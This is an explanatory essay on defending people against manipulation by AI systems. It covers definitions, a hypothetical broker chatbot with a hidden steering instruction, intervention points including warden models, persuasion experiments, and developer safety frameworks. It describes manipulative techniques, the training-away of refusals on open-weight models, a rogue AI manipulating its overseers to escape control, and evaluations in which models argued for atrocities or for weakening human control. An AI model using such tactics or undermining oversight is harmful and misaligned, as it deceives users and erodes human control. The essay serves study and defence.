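# Defending people against manipulation by AI systems that no careful developer controls

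## What is AI manipulation, and where could it be stopped?

AI manipulation is the use of an AI system's output to change what a person believes or does by misrepresenting facts or exploiting the person's biases and emotions. It became a practical worry once chatbots could hold long, fluent conversations about money, health and politics. Some companies that build these systems now limit how far their products may go in changing people's minds. But people also encounter AI systems that no careful developer controls, and they need other protection from those.

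Suppose a woman called Ruth has savings to invest and opens a chat with a broker's AI adviser, which presents three funds. Ruth wants the best return she can get, but the broker earns its largest fee on a fund that is not the best one for her. The adviser has an instruction, which Ruth cannot see, to steer her towards that fund. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built a similar scenario in *LLM Wardens* to study how people might defend themselves.

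### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means influencing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. This broad usage follows El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They add that a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, unlike coercion, where a threat leaves no real choice.

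Rational persuasion is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. If the chatbot set out the fees and likely payoffs of all three funds and then argued for one of them, Ruth could check the figures, and the argument would persuade her only if they were correct. Some writers use the word "persuasion" only for this honest kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, does so and treats manipulation as something separate.

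El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it is likely to shape what the user believes, prefers or does, works by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", and does so in a way likely to damage the person's own decision-making. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cognitive bias is a predictable error that such a shortcut can cause. For instance, people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so the chatbot could dwell on how far the other two funds might fall and say little about the same risk in the fund it favours. It could also mention a hopeless fourth fund only to make the favoured one look good in comparison.

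That formula doesn't mention emotions, but in the discussion around it El-Sayed and colleagues include cases in which someone triggers feelings that run against a person's considered judgement. A workable short definition therefore has to name emotions as well as biases. Not every appeal to feeling is manipulative, though. If Ruth would lie awake over a volatile fund, she has a good reason to pick a less volatile one, and an honest adviser would bring that up.

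Deception is the kind of manipulation that tries to create a false belief. Telling Ruth that the favoured fund has the lowest fee, when it has the highest, is deception. Frightening her about a penniless old age until she signs may not be deception, because every statement could be true.

The definition concerns how a message works on its reader, whether or not anyone intended the effect. This makes it convenient for software, because we don't have to decide whether a language model can intend anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, sets a somewhat stricter standard. It describes manipulation as deliberate and requires rational persuasion to have transparent goals. Ruth's adviser fails that requirement before it has told her anything false, because its goal is hidden.

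Both papers also distinguish harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. If the favoured fund does well, Ruth has lost no money, but the chatbot has still bypassed her judgement. An honest adviser, by contrast, could argue carefully from incomplete information and leave her poorer without manipulating her. Whether she gained or lost money therefore doesn't settle whether anyone manipulated her.

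Reading the transcript may not settle it either. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise while shaming the client about their body. A chatbot can likewise recite accurate figures and flatter Ruth in the same sentence. Philosophers disagree about where the line is, and even about whether manipulation has to be covert.

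### How a chatbot comes to favour one fund

A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes the replies, is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights over weeks or months as the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes consumer advice, textbook finance and a great deal of sales patter, so a pre-trained model can imitate any of these.

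Post-training is further training that gives this raw imitator a particular manner and purpose. One method is to train the model on examples of good replies. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a number for how good the reply is, based on a smaller set of judgements or results that people have supplied.

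An operator can also use a reward model to steer a chatbot without changing the chatbot's weights. The operator has the chatbot draft a dozen replies, scores them with the reward model, and sends the user only the highest-scoring one.

The chatbot drifts towards whatever the reward model is trained to score highly, which could be pleasing customers or getting them to buy the high-fee fund. If the score is based on purchases, it is the same whether a customer bought for good reasons or because the chatbot had frightened her. Persuasion post-training here means extra training or output selection that makes a finished model better at changing minds, and it can reward honest and dishonest methods alike.

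The broker may not need any of this. Besides the model, the product Ruth uses includes a chat window, written instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts, and perhaps a filter on harmful content or access to her account details. One line in those instructions could be enough to start the steering. Wachowiak and colleagues set up their dishonest broker this way, by giving an off-the-shelf model a hidden goal and telling it to stay in character.

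### What gatekeeping covers, and what it may miss

Gatekeeping means the limits a developer puts on its own systems. The developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one to trick a customer. It can write usage rules that forbid covert selling. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it only through a monitored connection, so that it can spot abuse and close the abuser's account. Or it can decide not to release a model. Most of these measures depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself.

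An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", though the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Publishing the weights is useful because researchers can examine the model directly, a clinic can run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt it for their own use.

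It also ends most of the developer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and that nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Anyone with enough skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, then pass the altered copy to others who lack that skill. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable ones to come mainly from people with money and expertise.

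Altered open-weight models are therefore one source of manipulation that gatekeeping may miss. In Ruth's case, the "broker" might be a fraudster who has downloaded a model, trained away its refusals, tuned it to close sales and put it behind a respectable-looking website. The original developer may have been very careful, but it would never learn that Ruth exists.

A more ordinary source of manipulation is a company whose interests conflict with its users'. In this case, the broker is genuine and licensed but makes more money when Ruth chooses badly. Nobody has to break a safeguard if the instructions to the model read like normal salesmanship. The developer can also have a conflict of interest if it sells advertising inside the chat or earns more the longer people keep talking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many companies have begun placing sponsored content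 in AI conversations or putting AI sales agents on their websites.

Manipulation can also come from a rogue system, which is an AI system that pursues an aim neither its developer nor its user authorised. Suppose the broker wants its customers to get impartial advice and instructs the chatbot to give it, yet the chatbot still pushes the high-fee fund. Training could produce this by accident. If the best fund was also the one that sold most during training, advising well and closing the sale would have earned equal rewards, and the model might have learned to close the sale. The same *International AI Safety Report* considers the possibility that manipulative output could help an AI system escape the control of its overseers. In that case the target would be the broker's compliance officer rather than a customer.

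A rogue system need not be open-weight. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and a model could just as well go rogue inside the company that built it. The sources can also overlap, for example when a company with a conflict of interest builds its adviser on an altered open-weight model.

### Four points at which to intervene

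For the chatbot to affect Ruth's savings, someone has to have access to a model, the model has to generate a message, a channel has to carry the message to her, and she has to act on it. Somebody could stop the manipulation at any of these points.

Developers can defend people at the level of the model by filtering its training data, training it to refuse to deceive customers, and testing for manipulative replies before release. This is the most thorough defence, since a model that will not mislead Ruth will not mislead anyone else. But only people who hold the model's weights and want an honest adviser can use it. The developer of an open-weight model has to get this right before publication, because afterwards other people can undo the work on their own copies.

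Access controls set who may run the model, and on what terms. A developer that keeps its weights can check the identity of business customers, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and cut off a broker whose instructions turn out to be dishonest. For open-weight models, the sites that host downloads can remove altered versions. This will deter a casual user, but not a determined one with a saved copy. If the system itself is rogue, the useful limits are on what it can do. For example, the broker could prevent the adviser from moving money or from contacting Ruth outside the chat.

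The channel is whatever brings the message to her, such as an app store, a search advertisement or a messaging service. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. If so, the channel is a serious obstacle for a manipulator. Platforms can remove fake accounts, label AI-generated content, or check that an advertiser claiming to be a licensed broker is one. They can also ask for provenance, meaning verifiable information about where a message, image or recording came from. Identity checks and provenance would hinder the fraudster, but they would do much less to stop the genuine broker, whose message does come from the firm it claims to come from. Labels can also be evaded, because someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can strip out any marking built into it.

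The remaining place to stop the manipulation is with Ruth herself. She might use a warden model, a second AI model that watches the conversation and privately warns her of manipulation. The version that Wachowiak and colleagues designed sees only the chat, not the first model's private reasoning, and it cannot block anything, so the decision stays with her. She might have had inoculation, which means seeing weakened examples of a manipulative technique in order to resist it later. She might hear the case for the other two funds from someone with no fee at stake, or look up the favoured fund's record with a fact-checking tool that many people share and correct. These protections don't need the manipulator's cooperation, and they apply whether the manipulator is a fraudster, a firm or a rogue system. But Ruth has to have them in place and then heed them. A warden also has to distinguish manipulative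 messages from merely forceful ones, which raises the earlier difficulty of defining manipulation.

Law can act at any of the four points, through the people who control them. A legislature can forbid hidden instructions like the broker's, require a platform to verify its advertisers, or let Ruth claim compensation for her losses. But a law can only be enforced against a person or firm that can be identified and reached, which may not be true of the fraudster.

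Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several independent safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. The safeguards here are not equally available against every source of manipulation. Once the fraudster is running an altered model on his own machine, the developer has little control over the first two points, and Ruth's protection depends on the channel and on the safeguards she has at her own end.

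## How well can AI systems change people's minds?

How much protection Ruth needs depends on how persuasive the adviser is. Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion by paying people to chat with an AI system and measuring how much their opinions change. In these experiments, the best systems are now more persuasive than skilled humans. There is much less evidence that they have the same effect on people who aren't paid to listen.

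### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far. The team, based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They released the results in June 2026 and later revised the paper.

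In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, and the researchers didn't tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between participants who had a persuader and the control group, adjusted for initial ratings.

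Suppose the stance is that Britain should lower its voting age, and the control group ends at an average of 45. An effect of 13 points means that a comparable group exposed to persuasion ends at an average of 58. Everyone may have shifted a little, or a few people may have changed their minds completely while the rest didn't change theirs, so the effect doesn't mean that 13% of people switched sides. Simon compares a 10-point effect to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

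Hackenburg and colleagues tested the AI systems against four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The random laypeople were British online workers. To find more talented laypeople, the team ran a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy stances that everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win a £1,000 prize. The canvassers, who joined in a later experiment, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations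 in their careers.

The AI systems were also better at converting opponents. Among people who began by opposing the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Even the best human persuader was an estimated 4 points behind the AI average. The method behind that estimate pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Without this adjustment, only three human scores were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

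The team then tried to help the humans. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After this they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it counts only the AI conversations from the debaters' original experiment, and the table averages over three experiments.)

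Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did close the gap. A debater had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With messages about as long as the debaters', each delayed by about 92 seconds, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

People can move a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence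 more.

That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. Clark's *Import AI 462* reported figures from the paper's first version, which put the ratio at "nearly 3x" and the AI's lead at 10.8 pence. The lead is now 14.7 pence. The ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 rated their policy stances a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers detected no effect from either kind of fundraiser. A single chat with an AI system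 therefore has a small effect on opinions months later. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated chats would sustain or increase that effect.

### Why more information seems to win

The results for the slowed-down AI suggest that the advantage comes from how much information a persuader can deliver in the time available. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between humans and AIs.

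Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. If charm had been the main source of the AI's advantage, we would expect enjoyment and feeling understood to have fallen the most.

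This evidence isn't conclusive. The restriction changed the length and speed of the messages together, and the 89% describes averages for 13 groups, not individual conversations. The experiment's rules also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. But participants in the unrestricted and slowed-down conversations were talking to the same kinds of model with the same persuasive strategy, so it is hard to see what besides length and speed could explain most of the difference.

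Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why extra claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In that last case, the AI's long, factual replies would be persuading through a mental shortcut, which would make them closer to manipulation than they look.

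The claims don't have to be true, either. The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the partner had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). If Ruth's adviser gave her 37 claims about three funds in a quarter of an hour, she probably couldn't check them all, and her sense of whether the adviser was lying wouldn't help her much.

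People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen no point in arguing with it. Hackenburg's participants didn't know what they were talking to, so an AI system that people recognise as one might be slightly more persuasive than his results suggest.

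Researchers haven't settled how much back-and-forth conversation adds to an AI system's persuasiveness. Simon reports that in a 2025 experiment with 19 language models, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than single written messages. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither tailored messages nor long exchanges with a chatbot were more persuasive than one basic argument.

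### Voters, earlier studies and Reddit

Opinions about a policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested this with chatbots that argued for one side during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

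The effects in Canada and Poland reached 10 points. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in ten participants in those two countries changed their answer when asked how they would vote if the election were that day, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. Americans may have changed their answers less often because they had been hearing about Trump for most of a decade. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement.

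The researchers had told these participants that they would be talking to an AI, so the effect didn't require people to mistake the chatbot for a human. The chatbots relied on facts, or what looked like facts, and were far less persuasive when instructed not to use them. About a third of the effect on American participants remained a month later. Rand cautioned that people who say they intend to vote for a candidate may not do so.

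AI systems haven't always been more persuasive than people. Hölbling and colleagues (2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant difference, on average, between AI and human persuaders. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that results varied widely across the studies, and that the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message explained most of the variation. But seven studies are very few for separating the effects of three factors. Hackenburg's experiments used both newer models and live conversation, so comparing their results with the older average doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

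In all of these experiments, the researchers used volunteers and had to treat them decently. A team from Zurich did neither when it tested a language model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The team posted the model's replies from anonymous accounts without telling anyone. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reports that these accounts changed minds more often than 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had paid raters judge the same model's arguments in the style of that forum, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

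The experiment was clearly unethical, because the forum's members had agreed to argue with other people but not to be subjects in an experiment, and the AI lied to them about who it was. It posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A rape victim could have confided in an AI that claimed to be one too. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash, so its figures haven't had the scrutiny that a published paper would have received.

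Linch thinks that the dishonesty nonetheless makes the result more informative about real manipulators, who won't follow a code of research ethics either. A controlled experiment can't easily measure how much more persuasive a model becomes by inventing a painful past, so the other studies may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do. But members of r/ChangeMyView go there to have their opinions challenged, so this audience was unusually willing to listen.

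### The missing effects in the world

If AI systems can out-argue champion debaters, political campaigns and intelligence services should be getting results from them by now. Tadepalli looked for such results after the November 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any, though his evidence varies in strength.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, but Tadepalli writes that they acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

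This makes an enormous effect less likely but is consistent with a moderate one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Advertisements are also one-way messages, whereas Hackenburg and the *Nature* team tested conversations.

A chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still make almost no difference to an election, because so few voters may reply to it. Tadepalli cites a campaign that had a chatbot text voters and reported that only 1.7% of them replied. Of those who did, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. If such a campaign texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply. Even if every one of them had a full conversation and moved by 13 points, the average shift across the whole list would be only 0.22 points. If the effect then faded as it did for Hackenburg's participants, about 0.03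 points would remain after several months.

OpenAI's first report on covert foreign propaganda, from 2024, described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation breaks through to real audiences, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the models have improved since then, and the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it is more likely to have missed skilful ones.

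Simon and Tadepalli both attribute most of the gap to attention. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, whereas a canvasser has to stop a stranger from closing the door. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying for it, and that differences in how many people see a message can matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

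Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That is a worthwhile saving for a campaign, but the model's output costs very little, so most of the remaining expense presumably goes on reaching people.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who join these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly and trust the AI by default. The evidence on trust is mixed. The *Nature* participants knew they were talking to an AI and their views still shifted, and Tomaino's results suggest that this knowledge can even make the AI more persuasive. But all of them had signed up for a study, and they might be warier of an unexpected message from a campaign. The smaller effect among American voters is consistent with the idea that strongly held beliefs are harder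 to change.

The low stakes may be another reason. Linch objects that Hackenburg's donors were giving away fractions of a pound, which may not tell us much about ordinary donations. A person who gives 70 pence of an unexpected pound might not agree to a monthly payment from their own account. Similarly, how people say they would vote may not tell us much about how they actually vote.

Linch estimates that, overall, AI persuasion currently falls somewhere between the median human and the median professional. He counts building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole society takes for granted, as well as winning an argument in a chat window. This is broader than what Hackenburg measured, so his estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Hackenburg's results. He also gives his general impression of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and says he is moderately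 uncertain. Because his estimate depends on how he weighs these two kinds of evidence, it can't settle which kind is the better guide.

The attention problem is also much worse for some persuaders than for others. A campaign that texts strangers has to interrupt them, but a chatbot that people already consult doesn't. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and politics is among the subjects. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about the election. To give them some, he set up profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site. This wasn't underhand, but it shows that campaigners expect voters to ask chatbots about elections.

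Ruth, too, opened the chat herself. She wants advice, has set aside time for it, and may act on it the same afternoon, before the effect has had months to fade. The experiments may be a better guide than the midterms for someone in her position. Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't rule this out, since he limits it to politics and social media and sets aside cases such as an AI system that controls a platform's recommendations.

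### What would settle the dispute

Some people reply that nobody has seen much AI persuasion because it is hard to see. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) argues that journalists and the public can object to a misleading billboard because everyone can look at it, whereas only the user sees what a chatbot tells them, and no outsider audits the conversation.

Influence could also be too slight for any one person to notice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research in which language models rewrote people's posts on contested topics. The models shifted the posts' positions in consistent directions, even when told to preserve the meaning. When the researchers used real social network data to simulate how such posts spread, the small shifts added up to a gradual change in opinion.

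But a simulation can only show what would happen if its assumptions about people were right. Private influence is hard to detect, which is a reason to look harder for it but isn't evidence that it is happening. The difficulty does weaken any argument that influence is absent because nobody has observed it, especially for effects of the size calculated above. If people's ratings vary by about 30 points, a trial would need roughly 300,000 people in each group to reliably detect an average shift of 0.22 points, and nobody could pick out such a shift from an election result.

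A large field trial could provide better evidence. A campaign could randomly assign the voters on its list to receive messages from a chatbot, messages from human volunteers, or no messages. Weeks later, a separate polling firm would survey all three groups without mentioning the campaign. The comparison would have to include everyone on the list, whether or not they replied to the messages, because people who reply to a campaign are unlikely to be typical voters. The trial would measure the combined effect of whether people pay attention to the messages and whether the messages persuade them.

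To tell them apart, the campaign could begin with a neutral greeting. Software would then assign each person who replied, again at random, to a persuasive conversation or one on an unrelated topic. If the persuasive conversations moved people by 10 points or more but only 2% of voters ever replied, Simon would be right that attention is the bottleneck. If people replied but barely moved, the experimental estimates of how persuasive AI systems are would be too high, perhaps because paid volunteers are more trusting or hold weaker opinions. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a step toward such a test with a social media chatbot designed to reduce prejudice against transgender people.

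A charity could test the objection about small stakes more cheaply. It already writes to its supporters to ask for money, so it could have a chatbot answer a random half of those who reply and its usual staff answer the rest. It would then compare how much of their own money people in each group gave, and how many cancelled a regular donation within the year.

Neither trial would tell us much about an assistant that someone uses every day. To study that, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree beforehand that their assistant might be biased on certain subjects. Each volunteer would then use either a biased or a neutral version for several months, with regular surveys to show whether the effect of each conversation fades before the next one or adds to the effect of earlier ones. The volunteers might be more on their guard than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate the effect,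 but they would have consented to take part, unlike the members of r/ChangeMyView in the Zurich team's experiment.

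## Why does restraint by leading developers leave people exposed?

Leading AI developers train their chatbots not to manipulate users, forbid customers from running covert influence campaigns, and sometimes test a new model's manipulative abilities before releasing it. How well these measures work varies between companies, and even between versions of the same model. But if they worked very well, they would still cover only the models that those developers control.

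### What the leading developers have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, rules out targeted or large-scale manipulation. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which means helping people to make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "red line" principles hadn't changed. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

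Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

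Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers, in which AI judges rated how closely the models' replies followed their developers' own documents. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The auditors mostly used each developer's own model as the judge, so a model and its judge could have shared blind spots. Both companies have since replaced these models.

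Developers make their more formal commitments in safety frameworks. In these documents, a company names the capabilities it considers most dangerous and says what it will do if a model acquires them. For example, it may promise not to release such a model without strong enough safeguards.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, according to the definition Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

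OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's change to handling persuasion through its terms of service was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously, found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than helping someone build a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

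OpenAI's case is stronger on some of its criteria than on others. The harm from persuasion is rarely instantaneous or irremediable, because a false belief usually takes time to do damage and somebody may correct it first. Ruth, who could move her savings the same afternoon, is an exception. The objection about measurement has weakened since 2025. The contest with expert debaters showed that researchers can now estimate the effect of a single political conversation to within a point or two, but they still can't measure what happens when millions of people talk to the same system for a year.

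Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI still bases its own practice on the older Preparedness Framework. The company was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the status of persuasion could change again.

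Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model would reach this threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

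### Models that argue for terrible things

A company can have a threshold for manipulation and still release a model that will argue for almost anything. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to persuade someone of a harmful claim when instructed to. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a person who rejects the claim, and the model under test has three rounds of messages in which to persuade them. GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. When three researchers labelled a sample, GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time.

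The test uses 600 claims in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial political views, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture and mass murder. It counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed, because trying out arguments for mass murder on real people would be unethical.

All ten models in the first study argued for every harmless claim, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. They differed much more on claims that almost everyone condemns. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated person of these more than half the time, and Claude 4 Opus did so about 30% of the time. Two smaller Claude models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, refused almost all of these requests. So an open-weight model can be among the most cautious when its developer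 releases it.

The researchers reported their findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions of the companies' models then made far fewer attempts to persuade, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from FAR.AI, the safety organisation that led the work. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested the next round of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the condemned acts less than 10% of the time, but they refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control only 15–20% of the time.

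Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost everything, including mass murder and child sexual abuse. The standard instructions include one sentence describing the exercise as a research study and another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When the researchers deleted both, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the condemned claims. Setting the model to reason for longer reduced the rate from about 90% to about 25%, whereas the GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at every setting. The rate had varied widely across successive Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend towards refusal.

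These results show that a developer can almost eliminate such attempts but can also lose that improvement in its next model. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in February 2026.

Google had also run its own manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro. It reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but said it had seen no evidence that these attempts were more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of a participant changing their mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, although the test had too few data points to rule out chance. They conclude that the model is probably more persuasive as well as more willing to persuade. That is a reasonable guess, but the data don't support much confidence in it. A test that can't distinguish a doubling from chance is a problem for a company that wants to know when a model crosses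 a threshold.

### Can a developer leave persuasion out?

Even if every leading developer solved these problems, so that none of their models ever tried to manipulate anyone, people like Ruth would arguably still be exposed. The argument rests on four claims: developers can't remove persuasive ability from a useful model, cheap methods make small open-weight models persuasive, nobody can take back published weights, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

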